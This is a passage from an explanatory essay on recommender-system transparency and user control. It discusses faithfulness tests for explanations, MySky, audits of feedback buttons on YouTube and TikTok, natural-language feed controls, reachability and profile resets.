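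In a study with 400 participants, Yao and colleagues found that people generally preferred the explanations that scored well on this test, which suggests that people don't generally prefer neat explanations to faithful ones.

*From Top-1 to Top-K* (Nguyen, Pham and colleagues, 2026) compared eleven explanation methods using a version of the test that takes less computation. They kept the model fixed, deleted the cited items from its input, and checked whether the recommendation dropped out of the top three. The results below are for three of the methods on a standard set of film ratings, where the average user had rated about 95 films.

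| Method | Films cited, on average | Recommendations that dropped out of the top three |
|---|---|---|
| PRINCE | 10.3 | 14% |
| ACCENT | 1.0 | 18% |
| LXR | 11.2 | 81% |

LXR did far better than the others, but an explanation like "because you watched these eleven films" is a lot to take in. ACCENT's explanations are the length users are used to, but they failed more than four times out of five.

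If a recommendation stays the same after the item cited to explain it is deleted, the explanation is not necessarily false. Someone who has watched thirty Westerns will keep getting Westerns after one of them is deleted from their history, although the Westerns are plainly the reason. No single film made the difference, so a faithful explanation would have to include the whole group.

Other methods score every item in the user's history by importance. To check the scores, Nguyen and colleagues deleted the history a tenth at a time, once starting with the most important items and once with the least important. If the scores are right, the recommendation should disappear sooner in the first run. With a method called LIME-RS, the recommended film was still in the top three at 15% of the steps in the first run and 60% in the second. On ratings of fashion items from Amazon, the figures were 14.7%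 and 15.0%, so the order of deletion made almost no difference. The average Amazon user had rated only five or six items, so there was little to rank. Still, a method that works on one platform evidently needs to be tested on another before it can be trusted there.

Some recommendations may have no short explanation. Some models learn from the whole network of users and items. For one such model, the most effective methods sometimes had to delete tens of thousands of interactions to remove a recommendation, and nearly all of those interactions must have belonged to other people. An accurate answer to Bob's question would be that the habits of thousands of strangers put the video there, and he could do very little with that information.

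A more basic problem is that some of TikTok's explanations have cited actions the user never took. In *Auditing Algorithmic Explanations of Social Media Feeds*, Mousavi, Gummadi and Zannettou (2024) ran automated accounts on the app and compared the reasons it gave with what the accounts had done. For an account that had never commented on anything, TikTok's explanations included "You commented on similar videos" for 34% of the recommended videos. The account's history is enough to show that this explanation is unfaithful, without retraining a model.

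### MySky

In September 2026 Jonathan Stray, of UC Berkeley's Center for Human-Compatible AI, and Renée DiResta, of Georgetown University, introduced MySky, a feed that is much easier to inspect. It runs on Bluesky, a social network that lets outsiders publish their own ranking algorithms. It was already in use as GreenEarth, which had over 60,000 daily users in late August, according to *GreenEarth is now MySky* (Stray, 2026).

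MySky's settings panel shows the stages of ranking in order. *Meet the algorithm you can actually control and understand* (DiResta and Kramer, 2026) gives an example in which 30% of the candidate posts come from accounts the user follows, 20% from posts those accounts liked, 25% from authors and topics the user has liked before, and 25% from whatever is popular. MySky then scores each post for predicted engagement and for how "constructive" it is, meaning whether it shows qualities such as reasoning, curiosity and respect. The two scores have equal weight by default. Finally, penalties keep any one author or topic from dominating the feed.

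Each post also has a "Why Am I Seeing This?" panel, which, according to AT Protocol's *MySky*, shows where the post came from and how much each ranking and diversity component contributed to its position. Suppose one post scores 0.8 for engagement and 0.2 for constructiveness, and another scores 0.4 and 0.7. With equal weights, the totals are 0.50 and 0.55, so the second post ranks first, and the user can see that its constructiveness score is the reason. She can check this by setting the constructiveness weight to zero, which makes the posts swap places. Nguyen and colleagues ran the same kind of test on films, but here the user can run it herself.

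Users can see the engagement score that the model predicted for a post, such as 0.8, but not why it predicted that score. A specialist could investigate further because the code is public. *MySky is an Open Reference Implementation for Good Social Media Algorithms* (Stray, 2026) presents this as part of the project's purpose, arguing that there should be at least one social media algorithm that anyone can use, see and study.

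MySky shows users that it personalises their feed, why it chose each post, and what it optimises. But the panels show only the current feed, not how it has changed. If Bob used MySky and his "liked authors and topics" gradually filled with people who doubt the moon landing, the slider for that category would still be at 25%.

### Understanding, and feeling that one understands

The Tech and Social Cohesion newsletter *Now You Can Choose a Constructive Feed* (2026) makes a sensible case for panels like these, arguing that most people will never audit a recommender but can understand an explanation and move a slider. That may well be true, but publishing an explanation does not show that anyone has understood it.

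Researchers can measure what a platform disclosed, what users understood, and what users feel they understand. They can check the disclosure against code, logs or a deletion test. To measure what users understood, they have to set a task, such as asking a MySky user which of two posts would rise if she gave engagement more weight. They might also ask Bob to estimate how much of his viewing in March was about conspiracies, then compare his answer with the log. Users' feeling of understanding is the easiest to measure, because it only takes a questionnaire, but it is the least informative about the other two.

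In *The Impact of Placebic Explanations on Trust in Intelligent Systems*, Malin Eiband and colleagues (2019) gave 30 people a program that recommended food. Some got no explanation, some got a real one, and some got a placebo, which was worded like an explanation but contained no information. The placebo seemed to earn about as much trust as the real explanation. With about ten people in each group, this is only suggestive, but it is a reason to be wary when a platform reports how well informed its users feel, since they may feel informed without being so.

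The same caution applies to an attempt to separate the effects of transparency from those of control. Wu, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Negotiating the Shared Agency between Humans & AI in the Recommender System*, designed an experiment around a mock news site, with five versions of the steps leading up to the recommendations:

- no explanation or choice, just the headlines;
- a notice about how the site uses personal data, which people could read but not refuse;
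- the same notice with the option to refuse;
- the notice that people could not refuse, plus a setting for how much of the news AI should recommend;
- the notice, the option to refuse and the setting together.

Each participant would use one version and then answer questions about how much control they felt, how transparent and effective the system seemed, how far they trusted it, and whether they would use it again. Everyone would see the same 12 headlines at the end, which the researchers had picked in a pre-test with 55 people to interest Democrats and Republicans about equally. To make the headlines seem personalised, the researchers would survey participants about their politics before sending them to the site.

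Wu, Liu and colleagues (2025) published the finished study, which had 161 participants, under the same title. Transparency alone did not increase people's sense of agency and may have made them feel more powerless. Their sense of agency did increase when they were also given control.

A notice might backfire because someone who reads that a site is collecting her data, and finds no way to refuse, mainly learns that she has no say. But we can't infer much from the result about better explanations. The notice in the 2024 design stated what data the site would use and that it would use them to improve recommendations, which is close to the first row of Bob's table. It did not explain why any headline appeared or how a reader had changed.

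The sample was also small. The original plan was for 500 people, or 100 per version. If the final study kept all five versions, each had about 32 people, so the study could easily have missed a modest benefit from transparency.

Under the 2024 design, people who refused data collection got the same headlines as everyone else, with a note claiming that the selection was random. Setting the AI's share to zero didn't change the headlines either. If the final study worked this way, people felt more in charge because of controls that did nothing, and a platform could produce the same feeling with a slider that has no effect.

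### Does knowing about an influence weaken it?

If a user understands a faithful explanation, the recommender might influence them less. The closest evidence comes from experiments on nudges, which steer people by changing how a choice is presented, without removing options or changing the incentives much. A typical nudge is a default, the option people get if they do nothing.

In *Warning: You Are About to Be Nudged*, George Loewenstein and colleagues (2015) gave participants a hypothetical form for recording what medical care they would want if they became too ill to say. Some answers were already selected. The researchers told some participants about these defaults before they filled in the form, and told others afterwards and let them change their answers. The defaults still influenced people's choices despite the disclosure.

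Hendrik Bruns and colleagues (2018) found a similar result for contributions of money in *Can Nudges Be Transparent and Yet Effective?* In their laboratory experiment, a default amount raised people's contributions to cutting carbon emissions. Telling people that the default might influence them, or telling them its purpose, or both, did not significantly change its effect.

This evidence is limited. Failing to find a significant difference does not show that there was none. Both experiments involved a single choice with a visible default, whereas a feed influences people through thousands of small selections. Many people are also happy to be nudged towards cutting emissions, but they might react differently to learning that a feed had picked a video because it predicted they would be too tired to stop watching.

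But if the finding does carry over, it could be reassuring or worrying. A default that still affects people's choices after it is disclosed is not covert in Colburn's sense. People may even take it as advice, which would be a good reason to follow it. But knowing about an influence may offer little protection from it, just as knowing how an optical illusion works does not make it go away. These experiments would give the same result whether people followed the default as advice or could not resist it.

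### What transparency is for

Even if disclosure does little to help people resist influence, it might allow them to consent to it. Someone who knows that an app will nudge her to exercise, and signs up anyway, has to some extent agreed to be nudged. This works best when the disclosure comes first and she has a real alternative. A report on how Bob has changed can only come after the change, when he may already be happy with it. Such a report could still matter to people who are only partly changed, or who like the result but object to how it was brought about. An app that wanted meaningful consent would therefore have to start reporting changes early and do so often.

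The strongest case for transparency is that it helps outsiders check what platforms do, even if the average user understands none of it. Researchers used automated accounts to establish how often TikTok's explanations cited comments that did not exist, and others could study X's ranking because the company had released its code. Outsiders have to keep checking, because findings go out of date as platforms change, and it helps if someone can compel a company to respond, as some laws now do.

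This kind of accountability could also extend to preference shift. The Better Feeds report from the Knight-Georgetown Institute (KGI) calls for publicly audited assessments of the long-term effects of platforms' algorithms. If these assessments measured changes in what users want, the public could learn roughly how much a feed influences people, even if no user ever opened a settings panel. The assessments would need to report more than averages, because a feed that turned one user in a hundred into a conspiracy theorist and didn't affect the rest might look almost harmless on average.

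## Whether users can steer what they see

Someone can understand her feed and still be unable to change it. Suppose Bob tires of moon-landing videos and wants to tell the app. He has control if he can find a button or setting for this, using it changes what he sees, and the change is the one he meant. An app that hid one uploader, or every video about space, would change his feed without doing what he asked.

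Whether a control exists is the easiest of these to check. Cameron Moy, a doctoral student at the University of Pennsylvania, checked the five platforms most popular with teenagers: YouTube, TikTok, Instagram, Snapchat and Facebook. According to the Annenberg School for Communication's *“Levers of Control” Teenagers Can Exercise Over Their Feeds on Social Media*, Moy identified nine common types of control, and the platforms vary widely in what they offer. Because this was an inventory of settings, it does not measure how many teenagers use them. Moy also points out that little is known about how the platforms label content or how these tools alter feeds.

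### What a user could reach

Before testing a recommender's controls, researchers can work out what users could achieve by using them as well as possible. Dean, Rich and Recht (2019), in *Recommendations and User Agency*, call an item *reachable* for a user if some allowed change to the user's ratings would make the system recommend it. Some systems let users change all their old ratings, while others only let them react to the latest recommendations. A user's *recourse* is the share of unseen items that the user can reach.

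Dean and colleagues apply this to matrix factorization, a common type of recommender that represents each user and item as a vector, a list of numbers learned from past ratings. To predict how much a user will like an item, it takes the dot product of their vectors, multiplying them entry by entry and adding up the results. It then recommends the item with the highest score.

Take four films with the vectors A = (1, 0), B = (0, 1), C = (−1, −1) and D = (0.1, 0.1). A user with the vector (x, y) scores A at x, B at y, C at −(x + y) and D at 0.1(x + y). Here are the scores for three users.

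| User's vector | A | B | C | D |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | 1 | 0 | −1 | 0.1 |
| (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | −2 | 0.2 |
| (−1, −1) | −1 | −1 | 2 | −0.2 |

D never comes first for any user, even the one at (1, 1), whose tastes point in exactly its direction. To beat both A and B, D's score of 0.1(x + y) must be greater than x and greater than y. Adding these two requirements gives 0.2(x + y) > x + y, which is possible only if x + y is negative. D's score is then negative and C's is positive, so C comes first.

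On a graph, D lies inside the triangle with corners A, B and C. Any point inside a triangle is a weighted average of the corners, so D's score is a weighted average of the other three scores and can never exceed the highest of them. Dean and colleagues prove more generally that if a system recommends one item at a time, the items that can come first are the corners of the smallest convex shape that contains all the items.

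D still ranks second for the user at (1, 0), so a list of two films would include it, and a system that removes films once people have seen them would eventually recommend it. That would happen soon in a catalogue of four films, but in a catalogue of thousands, a film could rank below hundreds of others.

Dean and colleagues then tested models trained on about 10 million ratings of 10,681 films. Their audit found that only about 60% of the films were available to people who had seen fewer than 100 films when each vector had 16 entries, compared with about 99% when it had 256 or 512. The audit uses a shortcut that can miss some available films, so the true figures may be higher. The films that failed the audit were generally less popular, and a film that the system never recommends is unlikely to get the ratings that might make it available.

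Larger models made more films available, but users needed more ratings to reach them. When people could edit their whole history, small models soon reached their limit, while large ones gave more recourse to people with long histories. When people could only rate five new films and not change their old ratings, smaller models gave more recourse, and a long history tended to reduce it, because the fixed ratings limited how far the user's vector could move. A platform that wants people to be able to change what they are recommended should therefore let them edit their history. It could also show them a few films at random, since rating five random films gave slightly more recourse than rating the five that the model predicted they would like best.

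Many recommenders choose items partly at random, so a later measure gives a probability instead of a yes-or-no answer. *Quantifying Availability and Discovery in Recommender Systems via Stochastic Reachability* (2021) calculates how high a user could raise their chance of seeing an item. One common rule, called soft-max, makes an item's chance proportional to e raised to the power of its score. Under that rule, no user vector could raise film D's chance above about 25%, roughly its chance if one of four films were picked at random. An extreme enough vector could bring film A's chance close to 100%.

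The 2021 paper found no trade-off between accuracy and reachability, which suggests that giving people more control need not make predictions worse. It also found cases in which the system would favour popular items whatever the user did.

*A Unified Causal Framework for Auditing Recommender Systems for Ethical Concerns* (2024) found that more randomness gave users more influence over their own recommendations, but also gave other users more influence over them. It also found lower reachability in a recurrent neural network than in matrix factorization, possibly because small changes to the data have little effect on large deep learning systems. The earlier finding that larger models made more films available may therefore not generalise. Commercial feeds increasingly rely on neural networks, so one person's clicks may have little effect on what those feeds show.

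A reachability score is an upper limit on what users can do. If a woman could get to a documentary only by giving one star to forty films she loves, the documentary would count as reachable, even though she would never discover this method and wouldn't want to use it. A low score therefore shows that users lack control, but they can also lack it when the score is high.

### What feedback buttons do

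Most people never re-rate old films and instead rely on feedback buttons to change their recommendations. In 2022 Mozilla, the non-profit behind the Firefox browser, tested how well these buttons work on YouTube. Its report *Does This Button Work?* draws on data from 22,722 volunteers who installed a browser extension that added a "Stop Recommending" button to videos. According to Popular Science's *Clicking ‘dislike’ on YouTube probably doesn’t do much to customize your feed*, pressing the button sent YouTube one of four signals, depending on the volunteer's test group: "Dislike", "Not interested", "Don't recommend channel" or "Remove from watch history". In a comparison group, it sent nothing.

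Mozilla then measured how often YouTube kept recommending videos similar to those people had rejected. Researchers reviewed about 40,000 pairs of videos, and a machine learning model helped them analyse the rest of the 568 million recommendations. CCStartup's *YouTube's dislike button doesn't do much, says new study* (2022) reports that, compared with a button that did nothing, "Don't recommend channel" prevented 43% of unwanted recommendations and removing a video from the watch history prevented 29%, but "Dislike" prevented only 12% and "Not interested" 11%.

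YouTube objected that Mozilla's method did not account for how the controls actually work, according to *The ‘You’ in YouTube matters very little*. The objection may be partly right, because a similar recommendation is not a failure if someone disliked one badly made knitting video but is happy to see others. But Mozilla's volunteers had pressed a button labelled "Stop Recommending", and it is hard to believe that they welcomed nearly nine in ten of the similar videos. Part of the problem is that neither "Dislike" nor "Not interested" makes clear whether the person is rejecting a video, a channel or a subject. The most effective option had a name that made its exact purpose clear.

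TikTok's "Not Interested" button did much better in a recent audit. To find out what a button does, researchers need to know what the same user would have seen without pressing it, so Kaplan, Patel and colleagues (2026) cloned accounts in *When 'For You' Isn't For You*. They ran automated accounts on simulated phones, recorded the viewing data each account sent to TikTok, and replayed it from new accounts. TikTok then treated the clones as if they had watched the same videos. In a check, the clones got about as many cooking videos as the original.

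The researchers chose cooking, fitness and sports betting as topics. For each one, an account searched for the topic, watched 25 of the results and then scrolled through 200 videos in its feed, watching those on the topic and skipping the others. Cooking made up 44.5% of the feed for the cooking account, compared with 8.5% for an account that skipped every video. For sports betting the figures were 44.5% and 1.5%, and for fitness they were 38% and 1.5%.

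The clones then went through another 200 videos. In a preliminary test on cooking, 30.5% of the videos shown to clones that kept watching were about cooking. The share was 16% for clones that skipped every cooking video and 4.75% for clones that marked each one "Not Interested". The last figure was statistically indistinguishable from that of an account with no interest in cooking. The main experiment had five runs per topic. The "Not Interested" button worked better than skipping in ten of the fifteen runs and about as well in the other five.

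Finally, some of the clones went back to watching the topic, while their twins kept rejecting it. Kaplan and colleagues counted a relapse when the account that went back got significantly more videos on the topic than its twin.

| Topic | Relapses after skipping | Relapses after "Not Interested" |
|---|---|---|
| Cooking | 5 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Fitness | 4 of 5 | 2 of 5 |
| Sports betting | 2 of 5 | 1 of 5 |

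The contrast with YouTube is smaller than it looks. The TikTok accounts rejected every video on the topic for 200 videos in a row, which few people would have the patience to do, and they had no other interests to complicate the recommendations. Kaplan and colleagues say their results are compatible with real users' complaints that the button is useless, since a statistically significant drop can still be smaller than people expect. TikTok also puts the button in the "Share" menu, or behind a long press on the video, where many users may never find it.

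### Asking in your own words

A participant in a Princeton University study enjoyed an academic's posts about research but had no interest in their many posts about football. Unfollowing the academic would remove both, and blocking football words was too crude. A user can easily describe such a preference in a sentence, and platforms have begun to accept these sentences because language models can now interpret them.

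Threads, Meta's text-based network, launched a feature called Dear Algo in February 2026. Meta's *Control Your Threads Feed With New Dear Algo Feature* (2026) explains that a user publishes a post such as "Dear algo, show me more posts about podcasts", and the system adjusts their feed for three days. Other people can repost the request to apply it to their own feeds. Because these requests are public, they are poorly suited to sensitive topics, such as asking for fewer posts about miscarriage. In June Threads added a private version that lets users choose whether a request lasts one, three or seven days, according to Ammon News' *Social media’s next evolution* (2026).

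Instagram's "Your Algorithm" lets users see, add and remove topics. It reached the main feed in June 2026, after Reels and the Explore page. According to Instagram's explanation, which the Civic Tech Field Guide reproduces, the system gives each post coordinates, much like the vectors in the film example, so a photo of an actor's outfit ends up near a video about menswear by his stylist. The coordinates don't name topics, but a language model can label a cluster of posts "men's fashion", which gives users a topic they can remove.

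Facebook went further on October 13, 2026, when it began letting users describe their interests and give feedback in their own words. *You've Changed. Shouldn't Your Algorithm?* (Trattner, 2026) reports Meta's claim that recommendations can change within the same session, but notes that the system combines these instructions with its existing signals. *Don't like your Facebook feed?* (Bell, 2026) suggests in its subheading that users' control has limits.

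The Princeton study *Bonsai* (El Malki, Monroy-Hernández and colleagues, 2025) shows more clearly what happens when a feed depends on instructions alone. It presents a tool for making feeds on Bluesky. A user describes the feed she wants, and a language model turns the description into a list of sources and a set of topics to include or limit, which she can edit. The model then scores each post from 0 to 10 against her instructions, and the system drops any post that scores 0. She also decides how much relevance, recency and popularity count in the ranking. Bonsai does not learn from her clicks.

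Fifteen Bluesky users tried Bonsai for a median of 11 days and built 36 feeds. Seven other people then read the instructions for 14 of these feeds and rated 30 posts from each. They judged 70% of the posts relevant, 16% not relevant, and 7% to be posts that the system should have excluded. This is a rare attempt to measure whether a control does what the user meant, although the raters could judge what the user meant only from the written instructions. The participants were also unusual, since all but one were academics and they had volunteered for a study of feeds.

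Several participants liked being free to behave naturally. One explained that on an ordinary platform, a like or a reply can bring more similar posts, so she had to think about her future feed before reacting to a friend. Others followed colleagues out of politeness and were glad that their posts no longer filled their feeds.

Participants also found some preferences hard to put in writing. One wanted posts that matched their sense of humour but struggled to describe it, and another compared the problem to the American judge who could not define pornography but knew it when he saw it. One participant wanted to see less about a political conflict that was affecting their mental health, but felt it was wrong to write this down when other people had to live through it. Participants suggested combining instructions with examples, so they could point to posts they liked without explaining why.

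Bonsai sometimes accepted requests it could not carry out. One man asked for more people from his area, but Bonsai had no data on where accounts were. It suggested what it could, and he found the resulting feed overwhelming because it was full of strangers. A menu would not have offered location as an option, but a text box accepts any request, so a system that uses one needs to tell people when it can't do what they ask.

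### When instructions and behaviour conflict

Trattner, who studies news recommenders, imagines that a friend of yours is having tests for a serious illness, and you spend two weeks reading everything you can find about it. The results are reassuring and you move on, but your feed may keep showing you material about the illness. You could tell it to stop. If you later watched another video on the subject, though, your behavior would seem to conflict with that request.

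On most platforms a user's instruction is one signal among many, so later behaviour can outweigh it. Suppose a feed scores videos by predicted interest and shows only those that score at least 0.5. Disaster videos score 0.7 for one user. She asks for fewer, the system subtracts 0.3 from their score, and they disappear. Then a river floods near her home and she watches several reports about it. Her predicted interest in disaster videos rises to 0.9, which leaves a score of 0.6 after the subtraction. Disaster videos from all over the world return, although she never withdrew her request.

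Platforms have a reason to design it this way. People make requests hastily, forget about them and change their minds, while their behaviour is at least up to date. But behaviour is not an especially reliable guide to interests either. Meta asked Facebook users how well videos matched their interests and found that its earlier rules for inferring interests from behaviour had a precision of only 48.3% (*Adapting the Facebook Reels RecSys AI Model Based on User Feedback*, 2026). This means that when the rules identified an interest, they were wrong slightly more often than right.

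An instruction is also the best evidence a recommender is likely to get of a second-order desire. A man trying to give up gambling might mark every betting video "Not Interested" and then watch one on a bad evening. If the feed treats this as a change of mind and shows him more of them, his instruction fails in the situation he gave it for. The same response would help someone who dismissed cooking videos out of boredom and has started to enjoy them again. The recorded actions are the same in both cases, so the system can't tell from behaviour alone which response is right.

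Trattner's solution is to let users say how firm a request is. Showing less of a topic, pausing it for a month and excluding it until further notice are different requests, and the interface should distinguish them. A "show less" request can remain adaptive, as long as users know that it is. For firmer requests, Trattner proposes three requirements:

- A pause or removal stays in force for its stated duration unless the user deliberately changes it.
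- Users can suspend one interest that the system has inferred without losing the preferences they want to keep.
- The platform explains how it will choose recommendations afterwards.

Under these rules, the reader could watch reports about her local flood without cancelling her pause on disaster videos. She could also keep following her local newspaper and search for its coverage, because the pause would apply only to unprompted recommendations. A full reset of the feed would not give her this control, because the system would start learning from her behaviour again.

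Firm instructions can work against users who forget them. A woman who excluded politics during a bitter election, for example, might miss coverage of the next one. Giving the exclusion an end date solves most of this problem. The platform could also ask her whether she wants to lift it, but asking every evening would wear her down.

Current controls mostly avoid the conflict because their effects are temporary or weak. Requests on Threads expire within a week. Social Media Today reported that Meta described its older "Show More" and "Show Less" buttons as changing a video's ranking score only temporarily. TikTok is honest that its topic controls do not remove subjects entirely, but this limit leaves the gambler without the control he needs.

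Trattner suggests testing whether excluded topics return before the agreed date. Kaplan and colleagues' cloned accounts would suit this test well, because researchers could have one clone watch a few videos on the excluded topic and compare its feed with that of a clone that watched none.

### If hardly anyone uses the controls

A common objection is that user controls matter little because few people change their settings. Kaplan and colleagues, summarising earlier research, write that people rarely adopt features for limiting unwanted content because the features have problems with effectiveness and usability. Even among Bonsai's fifteen volunteers, who each got a $50 gift card for completing two interviews, only four put significant effort into improving their feeds and thought it was worth it. Five were satisfied with their first feed and decided that more work would not pay off. The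 other six were disappointed with theirs and either stopped using it or built a new one.

Low use can have several causes, and not all of them count against giving users control. Some people are content with their feed, some can't find the button, and some have pressed it, seen nothing change and reasonably given up. A platform could separate these groups by giving a random selection of users a more visible button and measuring how often they use it per video watched. Mozilla's study included a comparison of this kind. If use rose sharply, that would suggest the original design had kept it low, rather than a lack of interest.

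A control can also be worth having even if people seldom use it, like the right to change doctors. The five Bonsai users who did not change their feeds had already got roughly what they asked for.

Another reply is that the people who use controls help those who don't. For example, Instagram predicts how likely someone is to press "Interested" if the app offers the option, according to Meta's *Instagram Feed Recommendations AI system*. A model trained on such presses could use the feedback of a few people to improve the feeds of many. But people who don't use the controls would only get better guesses about what they want, not more control over what they see.

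The objection does hold against a platform that uses its settings to excuse its defaults. Trattner accepts that better controls cannot replace safe defaults for people who never open the settings. If 2% of users adjust their feeds, the default determines how the system influences the other 98%, so anyone assessing that influence has to look mainly at the default.

### Controls that only feel effective

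A more serious worry is that controls can make people feel in charge when they are not, as may have happened in Wu and colleagues' experiment on a mock news site.

Outside the laboratory, people are less easily satisfied with these controls. In Mozilla's survey of more than 2,700 YouTube users, over 39% felt that the controls had no effect on their recommendations, and another 23% reported mixed results. A Bonsai participant had muted 30 keywords on Bluesky to avoid politics but still saw political posts. People notice failures like these because they know what they asked not to see, but someone who asks for more variety, or for less content designed to make her angry, can't easily tell whether she got it.

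An ineffective control can be worse than none. The user may stop looking for a better app and may blame herself for a feed she could not have changed, while the company can say she chose the feed.

This is a reason to measure the feed instead of relying on how much control people feel they have. It doesn't count against controls that work. MySky lets users measure their feeds on a small scale, and outsiders can use cloned accounts to do so on less open platforms. Tech and Social Cohesion's *What would you tell your algorithm (if it listened)?* reports that a model bill from the Knight-Georgetown Institute would require platforms to take all reasonable steps to make their output consistent with users' expressed preferences.

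To test whether a change is the one the user meant, researchers would also have to ask her. They could record her request, show her a mix of posts from the feeds she would have had with and without it, and ask which posts fit the request, without telling her which feed each came from. If she judged that posts from both feeds fit equally often, the control would not have worked, even if she was satisfied with it.

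## Whether users can undo the influence

Undoing a recommender's influence can mean a *profile reset*, which returns the system's model of a user to a blank or earlier state, or *taste recovery*, which returns the user's own wants and beliefs to what they were before. People can want a reset without recovery. *Human self-determination within algorithmic sociotechnical systems* (Rakova and Chowdhury, 2019) cites a survey of 283 transgender people who had transitioned while active on Facebook, which identified the kinds of data that cause problems for someone trying to separate from a past identity. These people did not want to return to who they had been, but their old data still reflected that identity.

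### What a reset deletes

In November 2024, Instagram began testing a reset that clears a user's recommendations in Explore, Reels and the main feed, according to Meta's *Reshape Your Instagram With a Recommendations Reset* (2024). The app then starts personalising recommendations again based on what the user interacts with. The reset doesn't change which accounts the user follows, but the app offers a chance to review them and unfollow some. In the announcement, Meta doesn't say whether the reset also erases the record of what the user has watched and liked, which people can manage on a separate settings page.

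A reset can also delete feedback the user would rather keep. TechPP (2025) reports that Instagram's reset discards earlier "Not interested" marks, so content the user had rejected can reappear. Someone who had spent months marking betting videos "Not interested" would lose that protection.

YouTube users can clear their watch history, and this seems to stop past viewing from affecting their recommendations. In *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots*, Hosseinmardi, Ghasemian and colleagues (2023) used the same automated accounts for several experiments and cleared their histories in between. Their first measurements after clearing showed no trace of the topics the accounts had watched before.

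How long a reset feed stays clear depends on what the user does next. The closest available measurements come from new accounts, which should resemble reset ones. In Kaplan and colleagues' TikTok audit, one search session and steady watching were enough for a topic to fill about 40% of a new account's next 200 videos. A typical user of the Chinese short-video platform that Luo and colleagues studied sees about 400 videos a day. If TikTok users scroll at a similar rate, someone who reset the app in the morning and immediately resumed old habits could have much of the old feed back by evening.

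Someone who resets the app and doesn't search for the old topic might have longer before the app relearns their interest in it. Sports betting hardly appeared in the feed of an account that had shown no interest in it, so the app would have few early chances to relearn that taste. Cooking was more common, and in a separate check Kaplan and colleagues found that watching the cooking videos shown by default was enough to personalise a feed without any searching.

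Recommendations can also change without a reset if the user starts watching different videos. Hosseinmardi and colleagues had bots copy the viewing histories of real people who watched a lot of far-right news, then switch to the history of someone who watched moderate news. Within about 30 videos, the recommendations in YouTube's sidebar looked like those of a moderate viewer, whether the bot had copied 30 videos from the far-right-heavy history or 120. The homepage changed more slowly, with a few far-right videos still appearing 90 videos after the switch, and the effect of the longer history took longer to fade.

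The bots could switch because they had no tastes of their own. In another experiment, bots copied a person's first 60 videos and then followed only YouTube's recommendations. On average, the bots ended up with videos that were less partisan than those the person went on to watch, and the gap was largest for the heaviest partisan viewers. So the recommender was not what kept these viewers watching partisan videos, at least in early 2023, and clearing its memory would probably have changed little. The experiment can't show how they acquired the taste, and recommendations from years before may have contributed.

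### Why a taste can survive a reset

A small model with invented numbers shows how the two kinds of reversal differ. It starts with 1,000 people like Bob, all in their original state. Each week that their feeds show conspiracy content, 20% of those still in their original state convert, and no one converts back. After ten such weeks, 893 have converted.

Now the app resets all 1,000 profiles and stops showing conspiracy content. The result depends on how many converted users return to their original state each week.

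| Weeks since the reset | Still converted if 20% return each week | Still converted if 2% return each week |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 893 | 893 |
| 10 | 96 | 729 |
| 26 | 3 | 528 |
| 52 | 0 | 312 |

The profiles are blank from the first day in both columns. If tastes fade as quickly as they formed, ten weeks without the content reverses most of the effect of ten weeks with it. If they fade at a tenth of that speed, half of the converted users take about 34 weeks to return to their earlier tastes, and almost a third of the original 1,000 are still converted after a year. If the return rate is zero, the change is permanent, which is the case Carroll and colleagues' theorem covers.

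The table also overstates how well the reset works, because its figures assume that the content stays away, and converted people will look for it. If the feed relearned their interest within a week, the reset would be only a one-week break, and at the slower rate only about 18 of the 893 would return before the videos came back.

### Do the effects outlast the feed?

The best recent evidence on real return rates comes from *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026). The researchers paid 4,965 active American users to spend about seven weeks in the summer of 2023 on a randomly assigned feed, either the algorithmic one or the chronological one, which showed only posts from accounts they followed, newest first. Some participants were already using each feed, so the experiment measured the effects of both turning the algorithm on and turning it off.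 The figures below are changes in percentage points, compared with people who stayed on the feed they had.

| | Algorithm switched on | Algorithm switched off |
|---|---|---|
| Prioritises issues that Republicans stress | +4.7 | +0.9 |
| Finds the criminal investigations into Donald Trump unacceptable | +5.5 | −1.0 |
| Has a negative view of Ukraine's president | +7.4 | −0.8 |
| Follows a conservative account | +3.7 | +0.2 |

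Switching the algorithm off produced no statistically significant changes, as the right-hand column shows. A small sample is unlikely to be the reason, because three times as many people took part in that half of the experiment as in the other. If switching it off had undone its influence, the column would contain negative numbers about as large as the positive ones on the left. Neither switch detectably changed which party people identified with or how much they disliked the other side.

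Gauthier and colleagues trace much of the asymmetry to the accounts people follow. The algorithm showed people more posts by conservative activists, and some of them followed those activists, whose posts then appeared in their chronological feeds too. By the end of the study, the chronological feeds of people who had switched to the algorithm contained 60% more posts from conservative accounts than the feeds of people who had never switched. Going back to the chronological feed would therefore not have ended their exposure, and a reset like Instagram's would not have ended it either unless they also reviewed the accounts they followed.

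The experiment doesn't directly show that the effects persist, because nobody in it had the algorithm switched on and then off again. The people who lost the algorithm came from the three quarters of participants who had been using X's default algorithmic feed, while those who gained it came from the quarter who had chosen the chronological feed. Adjusting for age, education and similar traits did not remove the asymmetry, but Gauthier and colleagues acknowledge that people who want more control over their feed might also react differently to what is in it. To settle the question, researchers would have to switch the algorithm on for people who had not been using it, switch it off again for half of them, have some of that half unfollow the accounts they had picked up, and survey everyone a few months later.

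The effects of Luo and colleagues' sleep campaign also outlasted it, even though the platform boosted the celebrity videos for only a week and stopped boosting them for each user once one had appeared in their feed. But the effects seem to have lasted because the recommender had updated its estimates, not because the users had changed, so resetting a user's profile would plausibly have ended them.

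An influence can therefore persist in the profile, in the list of followed accounts or in the person. A platform could make its resets more useful by showing users which accounts they had followed after the app recommended them, and offering to unfollow those accounts all at once. It can do much less about changes in the person. Trattner similarly notes that tests confirming that a reset works as promised would not show that it reduces polarisation or improves anyone's mental health.

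### Barrier-to-Exit

Rakova and Chowdhury proposed a measure called *Barrier-to-Exit*, which is meant to approximate the effort a user must make before a recommender detects that their preferences have changed. They developed it on MovieLens, a university-run film recommendation site that relies on users' ratings.

First, it gives the user a score for each category of film in each period. Each film has a relevance m to the category, and the user gives it a rating r. The score adds up the products:

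c = m₁r₁ + m₂r₂ + m₃r₃ + …

Suppose Maya rates two films in January. The first has a relevance of 0.9 to horror and she gives it 5 stars, which adds 4.5 to her horror score. The second has a relevance of 0.5 and she gives it 4 stars, which adds 2. Her horror score for January is 6.5.

Second, it calculates her normal range. The upper threshold is the average of her recent scores plus two standard deviations (a measure of how much the scores vary), and the lower threshold is the average minus two. Both change as new scores come in. If her recent scores average 6 with a standard deviation of 2, the thresholds are 10 and 2. Rakova and Chowdhury then average the thresholds over all her categories. For simplicity, assume these averages are also 10 and 2.

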